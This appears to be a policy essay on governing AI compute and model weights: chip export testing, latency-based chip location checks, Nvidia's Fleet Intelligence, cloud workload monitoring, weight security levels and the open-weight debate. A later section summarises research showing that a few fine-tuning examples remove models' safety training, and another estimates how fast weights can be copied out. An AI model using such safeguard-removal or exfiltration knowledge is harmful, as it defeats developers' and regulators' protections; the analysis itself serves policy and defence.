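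Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory measures the chips' processing performance, memory speed, built-in memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips. If no measurement exceeds its declared figure, the laboratory issues a certificate, which the exporter sends to BIS.

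The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in Macau or Country Group D:5 may control it. The laboratory may not own any part of the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved in the sale, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and its clients then lose case-by-case review until they name another. But the exporter chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that often fails shipments could lose business. BIS could remove that pressure to pass shipments by assigning laboratories itself.

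The laboratory can select a representative sample to test, but the rule sets no minimum sample size. If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 were more powerful than declared, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time.

The procedure has been tried only briefly. None of the chips the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

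A laboratory certificate also doesn't help an inspector recognise a chip after export. But Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip can sign a message with its key to prove its identity, much as a bank card proves that it is genuine. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and considers a registry of chip identities achievable without new fundamental research.

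### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can prove its identity can also help to prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

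Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light moves about a third more slowly through glass fibre, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A regulator who wants a firm limit should use 1,500 km, since some radio links are nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

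How useful this is depends on how far the server is from the country being ruled out. Singapore is more than 1,500 km from mainland China, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to respond to a server there within about 0.8 milliseconds to rule out China. That leaves very little time for network delays and the chip's own processing.

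A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away, because the network may be busy or the data may have taken a long route. Chips that are switched off or on an isolated network do not reply at all. A failed check is therefore a good reason to send an inspector, but weak grounds for a penalty.

The method needs no new hardware on recent chips, and developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is less than the yearly rent of 50 H100s. The estimate excludes the staff needed to investigate failed checks. The method also depends on the chips' keys staying secret.

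### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia first offered location tracking through a monitoring service that customers could choose to install. When it described the service in December 2025, Nvidia said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service could estimate a chip's location from its communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

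Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May (Nvidia, 2026). A small open-source program on each server reports the chips' power use, temperature, workload and faults to an online service that Nvidia manages. Operators mainly want this information to find failing chips and idle machines. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a voluntary tool was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

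In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol their chips in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferential access to new chips. By default they did not have to share the chips' location with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader requirement that all neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

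TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after delivery. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement, a small part of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

Nvidia has not given a starting date, explained how it will verify locations during audits, or said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software works on three generations of chips, but its cryptographic check that a chip is genuine covers only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

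The new requirement is much stronger than the voluntary version, because a neocloud that refuses could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. But Nvidia profits from the sales that its software might cast doubt on, so BIS should be able to get the results directly and run its own checks. Physical inspections quickly go out of date. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company counted every unit at Megaspeed's sites, but a count cannot show where the chips went afterwards.

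### The Chip Security Act

Under the proposed Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

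The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill in early December, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

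An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia now requires customers to use its own tracking software, which makes the doubt about feasibility hard to maintain. The objection that tracking is untested is still partly valid, because nobody has published evidence of how well the software performs against an operator that wants to mislead it.

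The Act doesn't specify a technical method, so officials would have to choose one. "Inventory monitoring" could mean anything from a daily signed reply to a yearly count. Officials would also have to decide how often a chip must respond, how long an operator has to explain a missed reply, and who may see the records.

### Inferring what a customer is computing

Confirming a chip's location does not show whether it is doing undeclared work. Cloud providers do not normally read their customers' code or data, but they keep records for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what a regulator could learn from these records, using interviews with six commercial providers and a review of companies' privacy policies.

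| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most computation a customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Clues to the type and size of a job |
| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some do | A closer estimate of both |
| Code, training data and settings | No | The details of the model and how the customer trained it |

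Training a large model leaves a recognisable pattern in these records. Tens of thousands of accelerators run at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular ways and send little to the outside world, while machines that serve a finished model communicate constantly with its users.

Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. One group used records of more than 3,000 jobs on accelerators at MIT to distinguish between AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Other groups did about as well with scientific computing jobs, in some cases from power use alone. Heim and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to a commercial cloud. In these studies, the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were probably more alike than those of real customers.

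Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of a provider's 10,000 jobs are very large training runs, and the software misses 5% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs. It will probably find nine or ten of the runs, but it will also flag about 500 other jobs, so only about one alarm in fifty will be correct.

Heim and colleagues would reduce false alarms by first narrowing the search to the largest jobs. If the provider examines only its 40 largest jobs, and all ten training runs are among them, the same software should raise one or two false alarms. The provider would also ask those customers to declare what they are running, compare the declarations with its records, and follow up on any mismatch. It would then be using the software to choose whom to question, which suits the software's accuracy much better than automatic reporting to a regulator.

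This approach works best with honest customers. Ansari found no systematic test of how accurate the software remains when a customer tries to disguise its work. Each provider also sees only its own machines, so it may see only part of a project. At Google and Meta, the provider and the developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues call for extra outside scrutiny in such cases, because both sides of the business would gain from a false report.

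### Estimating the amount of computation

Providers can estimate the amount of computation more reliably than its purpose. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and the hours rented. This gives an upper limit because chips never run at peak speed all the time.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A customer that rents 500 H100s for 90 days can perform at most about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, even with the chip's fast 8-bit arithmetic, so the invoice alone is enough to show that the customer did not cross the threshold on those machines.

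A customer with 10,000 H100s could have performed at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations over the same period. If it used slower 16-bit arithmetic and reached 40% of peak speed, it performed about 3.1 × 10²⁵, which is still above the threshold. But it could have used all of those operations to answer users' questions rather than to train a model. To tell which, the provider would need information about the pattern of work or an honest declaration from the customer.

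The 12 million TPP threshold in BIS's November rule avoids this difficulty because it limits how much capacity a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. The drawback is that the same limit applies to a company that runs a translation service and one that trains a military model.

Training is also only part of what makes a model capable. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can get better results from a finished model by giving it more computation each time someone uses it. The main compute thresholds do not count this additional computation. Regulators could monitor it too, but that would involve individual users' requests, which are much more private than the total size of a training run.

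Electricity meters give a rougher estimate for whole sites. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average, which would be hard to notice in the electricity use of a one-gigawatt data centre. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead a regulator to mistake other work for AI training.

### Building checks into the hardware

Some questions require more than a provider's ordinary records. For example, a regulator might want proof that a developer did not use a prohibited dataset, without seeing the rest of its training data. Confidential computing could eventually provide such proof. It runs code in a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, and the chip signs a statement of which code it ran. Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, but Ansari reports that it could not yet protect a job spread across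 many GPUs, as large training runs always are. Nvidia had promised to add multi-GPU protection in a later generation.

Counting operations inside the chip would give regulators a better record than an invoice. Existing Nvidia chips have counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. One proposal would add thousands of security circuits to each chip, each with its own allowance of computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another proposal would put a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and route all the chip's data through the guard. The case would be easier to protect than circuits spread across the chip, but nobody has measured how much the guard would slow the chip down.

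The table gives Ansari's ratings for the main options, with the costs that follow from the way each one works.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Needs new chips? | Cost to privacy or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | In use | No | Reveals customers' activity |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term | No, if the chip can sign replies | Reveals where machines are |
| Confidential computing as proof of work | Needs research | Partly | A flaw could expose the data it protects |
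| Tamper-resistant operation counter | Needs research | Yes | Reveals how much a company computes |
| Off-switch with an expiring licence | Needs research | Yes | Whoever controls the licences can disable the chip |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative | Yes | Would restrict some legitimate work |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, but the pattern is convincing. The methods that already work mostly depend on a cooperative cloud provider. Rival governments verifying a treaty could not assume such cooperation, and the methods they would need are the least developed.

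Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into wide use. Regulators who started now would therefore wait about five and a half to eight years for widespread controls, and the millions of chips already in use would never have them. Ansari argues that these controls also depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last.

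Security features have often failed under attack. For example, researchers found one serious flaw after another in Intel's SGX, which is designed to protect code on ordinary processors. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering over hardware meant to prevent it, much as international nuclear inspectors use seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

An off-switch carries the greatest risk, because a government that controlled the licensing keys, or a thief who stole them, could shut down data centres in many countries. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. Location checks seem much better for now, because a mistake leads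 to an inspection, while a mistaken shutdown could stop a hospital's computers.

### Supervised supercomputers

The United States used human supervision to control exported supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s. The machines could help design nuclear weapons or break codes, and most came from the American company Cray Research or from Japanese manufacturers. The US and Japanese governments coordinated their export conditions, so a buyer could not easily avoid them by changing supplier. Buyers in countries that concerned the US government had to accept a security plan, which could include the supplier's staff on site, limits on who could enter, logs of who used the machine and for what, and visits by US officials.

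India wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 to forecast the monsoon. The Pentagon worried that Indian scientists might also use it for weapons research. In 1987, after long negotiations, the Reagan administration approved the X-MP/14, a weaker model with one processor. India agreed to use it for weather forecasting and to accept American supervision and usage logs at the site in New Delhi.

Logs suited this machine because a weather centre runs similar programs on a regular schedule, so a supervisor could notice an unfamiliar one. They would suit a commercial cloud less well, because it runs thousands of different jobs for customers who expect privacy. The closest modern equivalent to the weather centre's machine is a large cluster that one developer reserves for a declared training run.

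Supervision costs proportionally less at large sites. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so two posts would need ten. At $200,000 per person, they would cost $2 million a year, which is less than 1% of the yearly rent for 10,000 H100s at October's price but about a fifth of the rent for 400. Inspectors could live at the largest data centres and visit smaller ones at random.

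**Consent.** India accepted the conditions because it could not get a comparable machine without them, but it also began to build its own. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which unveiled its first PARAM supercomputer in 1991. PARAM linked many small processors instead of relying on one very fast one. China resisted visits by American officials for years and agreed to terms for them only in 1998. Strict supervision of Nvidia chips could likewise make Huawei's more attractive, especially if the inspectors all came from one country.

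**Obsolescence.** In the early 1990s export officials raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of TPP). In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as fast enough to fall under the export rules. By 2002 the United States let companies sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to countries such as India and China without an individual licence.

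Supervisors could end up guarding a once-rare machine after it had become slower than an office computer. The same could happen with H200s within a few years. Licences should therefore end supervision on a set date unless officials show that the chips still matter, so that inspectors can move on to newer machines.

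## Controlling where model weights are kept and who can copy them

Officials could supervise India's Cray because it stood in one building in New Delhi. Model weights are harder to supervise because they are files. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and it has no way to get the copy back.

### Copying a trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries ten billion bits a second:

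8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

That is about 13 minutes, or about 27 at two bytes per parameter. Training the same model may have kept tens of thousands of accelerators busy for months.

A developer can do little after model weights leak. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

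Developers can make model weights harder to steal by limiting the total rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days to copy out, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The limit hardly affects normal use, because it allows enough traffic for roughly 200,000 words of text every second. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025.

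A copy of the weights is useless without hardware, but one user doesn't need much. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of 13 H100s, so an operator would use two standard servers with eight each. At October's transaction price, those 16 chips cost about $44 an hour to rent. Serving millions of people takes a large cluster, which is easier to find and shut down.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a competitor trains a new model on a large number of the original model's answers. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, so the original model's developer also has to watch for customers who ask suspiciously many questions.

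### Four places to keep the weights

Lawyers have not settled what rights developers have over model weights. Copyright protects works with human authors, and a training program produces weights automatically, so developers may have to rely on trade-secret law. That law protects weights only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, and publishing them ends the protection. Developers therefore depend heavily on their contracts with anyone else who holds a copy.

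A developer has the most control when it keeps the weights to itself, even if they are on rented machines, provided it holds the encryption keys. It can retire a model whenever it likes, and its customers have no copy to keep using. If it goes bankrupt, a court-appointed trustee can sell the weights to pay creditors. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company, but it is unclear what a later owner would do with them.

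When a cloud provider hosts a developer's model, it holds a copy of the weights that the developer doesn't control. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for selling access to models, Amazon copies the model into accounts that it runs and the developer cannot enter. This keeps customers' prompts from the developer, but the developer has to trust Amazon to guard the weights and delete them when the contract ends. A contract offers little help after a leak. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of a model that Mistral had shared privately, and the company could only confirm that the model was genuine.

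Customers normally still own their files when a hosting company goes bankrupt, but getting them back can be slow and expensive. When the British data-centre company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked customers for nearly £1 million to keep the machines running while the data was retrieved. A developer with a copy of its model elsewhere would lose only computing capacity. Its main worry would be that someone might sell the old disks with the weights still on them.

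Businesses that depend on a small software company sometimes ask it to deposit its code with a third party, an arrangement called escrow. A hospital group that builds its record-keeping around one model could ask the developer to give an escrow agent a copy of the weights and the code needed to run them. The agent would have to release both if the developer went bankrupt or stopped serving the model for 30 days. US bankruptcy law also generally lets a customer keep using licensed trade secrets and copyrights if the bankrupt owner abandons the contract, provided the customer keeps paying.

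The hospitals would also need accelerators, staff who can run the model, and a new deposit each time the developer updates it. If the developer denied that a release condition had been met, the agent would probably wait for a court or arbitrator to rule. The deposit also creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. The developer could reduce that risk by encrypting the file and dividing the key among five people, any three of whom could unlock it.

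Publishing the weights is the only one of these choices a developer cannot reverse. The developer may keep some legal rights. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A developer can sue a company that breaks such terms or stop distributing the weights, but existing copies still work, even if the developer goes out of business.

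| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who can run them | Who can withdraw them | Insolvency or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Trustee may sell the weights, and customers may lose access |
| Hosted by a cloud provider | Developer | Provider, as the contract allows | Either party, as the contract allows | Developer must make sure the provider deletes its copy |
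| Deposited with a third party | Developer | Developer, and the customer after a release | Developer, if the customer agrees | Agent releases the copy, perhaps after a court ruling |
| Published | Developer, who may keep some rights | Anyone with enough hardware | Nobody | Existing copies keep working |

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has much stronger rights than an ordinary host. It holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 under the latest terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. These terms differ substantially from the agreement OpenAI (2025) described in October.

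| Issue | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access for developers | Only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | On any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same share through 2030, with a cap |
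| Confidential research methods | Shared until AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Transfers winding down |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under the October terms, an independent panel would have checked any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Billions of dollars could have depended on how the panel interpreted "most economically valuable work". The companies have now revised the terms to depend on dates instead, which should make a lawsuit over the definition less likely. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", in a report republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

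In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft defined "research IP" as the confidential methods used to develop models. The definition also covers models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI. It excludes the weights of other models, along with their architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning them, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these.

OpenAI did not mention weights in its April announcement. It told the Financial Times that it would stop transferring frontier research IP except where Microsoft needs it to sell products. If the October definition still applies, Microsoft has rights to the weights of models OpenAI sells but is losing its claim to models OpenAI keeps for itself. The companies could then disagree over a powerful model that OpenAI uses for its own research for a year before releasing.

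Exclusivity had already caused friction. In a joint statement in February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that Azure would host any simple request to an OpenAI model, even one made through OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. Before the April deal, Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over that $50 billion partnership. OpenAI can now sell through Amazon directly. A non-exclusive licence also fits better with the freedom OpenAI gained in October to publish the weights of some models, since anyone can copy published weights.

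The Irish Times says Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but the companies' own wording, "through 2032", suggests that the licence expires at the end of that year. The companies' wording is the better guide unless they have agreed to an unannounced extension.

Neither company said in its announcement what would happen if OpenAI became insolvent. If bankruptcy law treated the licence like other licences of trade secrets, Microsoft could probably keep running the models it already had until the licence ran out, but it could not make a bankrupt OpenAI train new ones. OpenAI also has reason to worry about a break with Microsoft, which it told investors provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI IPO Risk*.

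### Security levels for weights

Every host that receives a copy of the weights also has to protect it from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. It proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

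| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
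| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends, among other measures, keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and restricting the software through which they can be reached. It describes SL5, its highest security level, as out of reach at the time and probably requiring help from governments.

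Developers seldom say which security level they have reached. Anthropic still applied its ASL-3 security standard, introduced in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The standard aims to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. That puts it close to SL3, except that it does not cover the best-placed employees. In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated attacker who did not work for a state. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to set targets, which it may not have met. It aims for SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracks and higher levels for systems that could speed up or automate AI research.

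No company claims in these statements that it could stop a determined government. The statements are also the companies' own assessments, which outsiders can rarely check.

The risk of theft depends on the number of copies as much as on how well each one is protected. If a developer keeps its weights at five sites, and each has an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is nearly 10%. Using several cloud providers protects a developer from losing access to its model, but it also gives thieves more places to try. Before receiving a copy, a host should have to prove to an outside auditor that it meets the same security level as the developer.

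### The US licence requirement that never took effect

In January 2025 the United States moved to control exports of model weights as well as chips. The AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the export control list, under entry 4E091. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, would take nearly ten months to do that much computation.

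Under the rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. BIS would normally have refused the licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 allies, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025). Companies headquartered in those countries could have received weights without a licence in many cases, though not at sites in China or elsewhere in Country Group D:5.

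Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that the entry did not cover published weights, or closed models that a company had built from published ones with a limited amount of extra training. The entry also excluded any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published model. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American developer could have exported closed weights trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. This last exclusion made some sense because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one, although the amount of training is only a rough guide to which model is better. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria.

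The control would have applied outside the United States, even to models that foreigners trained abroad, if they used chips subject to US rules. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed US government permission to transfer its own model to another company in China. BIS would have had great difficulty detecting a transfer made without permission. American cloud providers were easier for BIS to reach. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS warned them to watch for diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handed over the weights.

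BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its licence requirement for model weights. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to BIS, the rule "has never been enforced". Jones Day describes the repeal without discussing weights separately, so a developer about to send a large model abroad should still check the current control list.

The November rule's limit on remote computing affects models only indirectly, because it controls the use of data centres abroad. The limit would not stop a developer from sending a finished model file from California to Shanghai, because doing so doesn't require a data centre abroad. Other rules, such as the Entity List, might stop the transfer.

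### China considers limits of its own

China may also restrict foreign access to its best models. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had spent the previous month discussing such limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. China's Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the state planning agency attended. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks.

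Two of those people said the officials discussed limits on both closed and more open versions of the most advanced models. The restrictions might apply only to future models, and Reuters could not establish when or whether they would take effect. One person said officials had also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups.

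Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed system in May, according to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The authorities could forbid publication of the most sensitive models or restrict them to domestic use.

In June, the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place. Chinese officials worried that the United States might use Mythos, which is skilled at finding software flaws, against China.

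An order to turn off a model works only while only the developer has the weights. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the government could have ordered the company to close its own service, but foreigners with a copy could have kept running the model.

### Hugging Face and Nvidia's promises

Anyone who wants an open-weight model will probably find it on Hugging Face. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million developers and over 200,000 companies as users, according to The Indian Express (2026). Those who publish models there keep whatever rights they have in them and can make users accept conditions before downloading. Hugging Face decides how people search the collection and can remove files from the site. So many people depend on it that a failure, or a break-in like the one in July 2026, could affect much of the industry.

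On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia already publishes more than 500 models on the site and owns stakes in developers and cloud companies that use it.

Jensen Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models "from every model builder" and would work with different clouds and accelerators. Nobody would need Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it, he said. Sceptics replied that Nvidia could keep those promises and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. AMD and other chipmakers use Hugging Face to test and tune models for their products, and might become reluctant to share their plans with a company that Nvidia owns.

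NDTV reports that the Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia's proposed purchase of Hugging Face would let it capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department also asked how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals or gain leverage over them, and who Hugging Face's competitors are. These questions add to its longer-running inquiry into how Nvidia sells chips. The department often asks companies for information about proposed mergers, and it may decide not to oppose this one.

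Where the licence allows it, another site can copy a public model from Hugging Face for little more than the cost of storage, and Alibaba's ModelScope already offers many of the same files. Competitors would find it much harder to reproduce Hugging Face's community of users or its free software, which many programs use to load models. Nvidia would gain most from control over details such as search rankings and default settings, and from records of which models developers download and which chips they run them on.

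Huang made his promises in a blog post, which gives AMD no clear right to sue if Nvidia breaks them. Promises in a court-approved merger settlement would be enforceable. When Google bought ITA, whose software many travel sites used to find flights, a 2011 settlement with the Justice Department required Google to continue licensing the software on reasonable terms and to keep competitors' confidential information away from its own travel business. But the obligations lasted only five years, and in 2018 Google closed QPX Express, a version of the software for smaller developers.

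A settlement for Hugging Face would need conditions that an outsider can test:

- Nvidia would publish how the site ranks models, and apply the same storage and download terms to every publisher.
- Competing chipmakers would get technical information as early as Nvidia's own engineers.
- Nvidia's sales and chip-design teams could not see data about individual users.
- An independent monitor could inspect the site's records, and an arbitrator would settle complaints within weeks.
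- Anyone could copy the public catalogue in bulk, subject to each model's licence.

The right to copy the catalogue may be the most useful of these, because it would still help after the settlement expired. If Nvidia began to favour its own products, another organisation could open a rival site with most of the same models. The monitor would matter more to the chipmakers, because a slightly worse default setting for AMD's chips is easy to introduce and hard to prove from outside.

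### Should governments restrict open weights?

People who want to restrict the publication of model weights point out that publication is permanent and that users can remove a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) opposes broad restrictions but accepts these points, citing a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues weakened models' safety training with as few as ten training examples. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes, and that existing techniques did not reliably prevent this. A criminal who downloads a model can do the same in private, and the developer cannot cut off their access.

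Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness. Qi and colleagues' attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model through its interface. This is a good reason to supervise fine-tuning services, but it does not make open and closed models equally risky, because OpenAI could inspect the training examples, test the altered model and cut off the customer. It could also improve its defences for everyone after finding the flaw, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a safer version and hope people switch to it.

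His argument about dependence is stronger. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs available in them. A hospital or ministry elsewhere can run a small open-weight model on its own servers, adapt it to a local language and keep patients' records in the country. Without open weights, it would have to send the data to a foreign provider, which could raise its prices or lose permission to serve that country. Cheap access to closed models would not remove this dependence, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June.

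Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards smuggled chips, unofficial copies and less supervised providers. The evidence for this is thin. He points to chip smuggling, including a network that the Justice Department accused of moving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Neither measures what happens when a government restricts open weights. Smuggling shows that determined buyers evade chip controls, but someone who wants an unpublished model has to steal it or persuade an insider to leak it.

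He proposes building checks into the hardware that runs the models instead of restricting publication. An international body, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the checks. Such hardware is still years away, and it would miss many small models, which people can already run on a personal computer. Hardware checks might eventually help with the largest open models, but they don't justify publishing a dangerous one now.

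Restricting open weights would sacrifice other benefits. Independent researchers can study how an open model works and keep using the same version, so others can repeat their experiments. Huang argues that open weights spread leadership in AI across more companies and institutions. Nvidia has a financial interest in this because it sells chips to many of those companies, but the argument doesn't depend on his word, since a start-up with its own copy of a model doesn't need permission from a competitor.

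In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that it did not have enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It compared what people could do with open models to what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. That is still the right comparison, but its result can change with each new generation of models. Restricting a model achieves nothing if a stronger published model already gives useful help with cyberattacks, but publishing the first model that gives an amateur serious help with a biological weapon could do irreversible harm.

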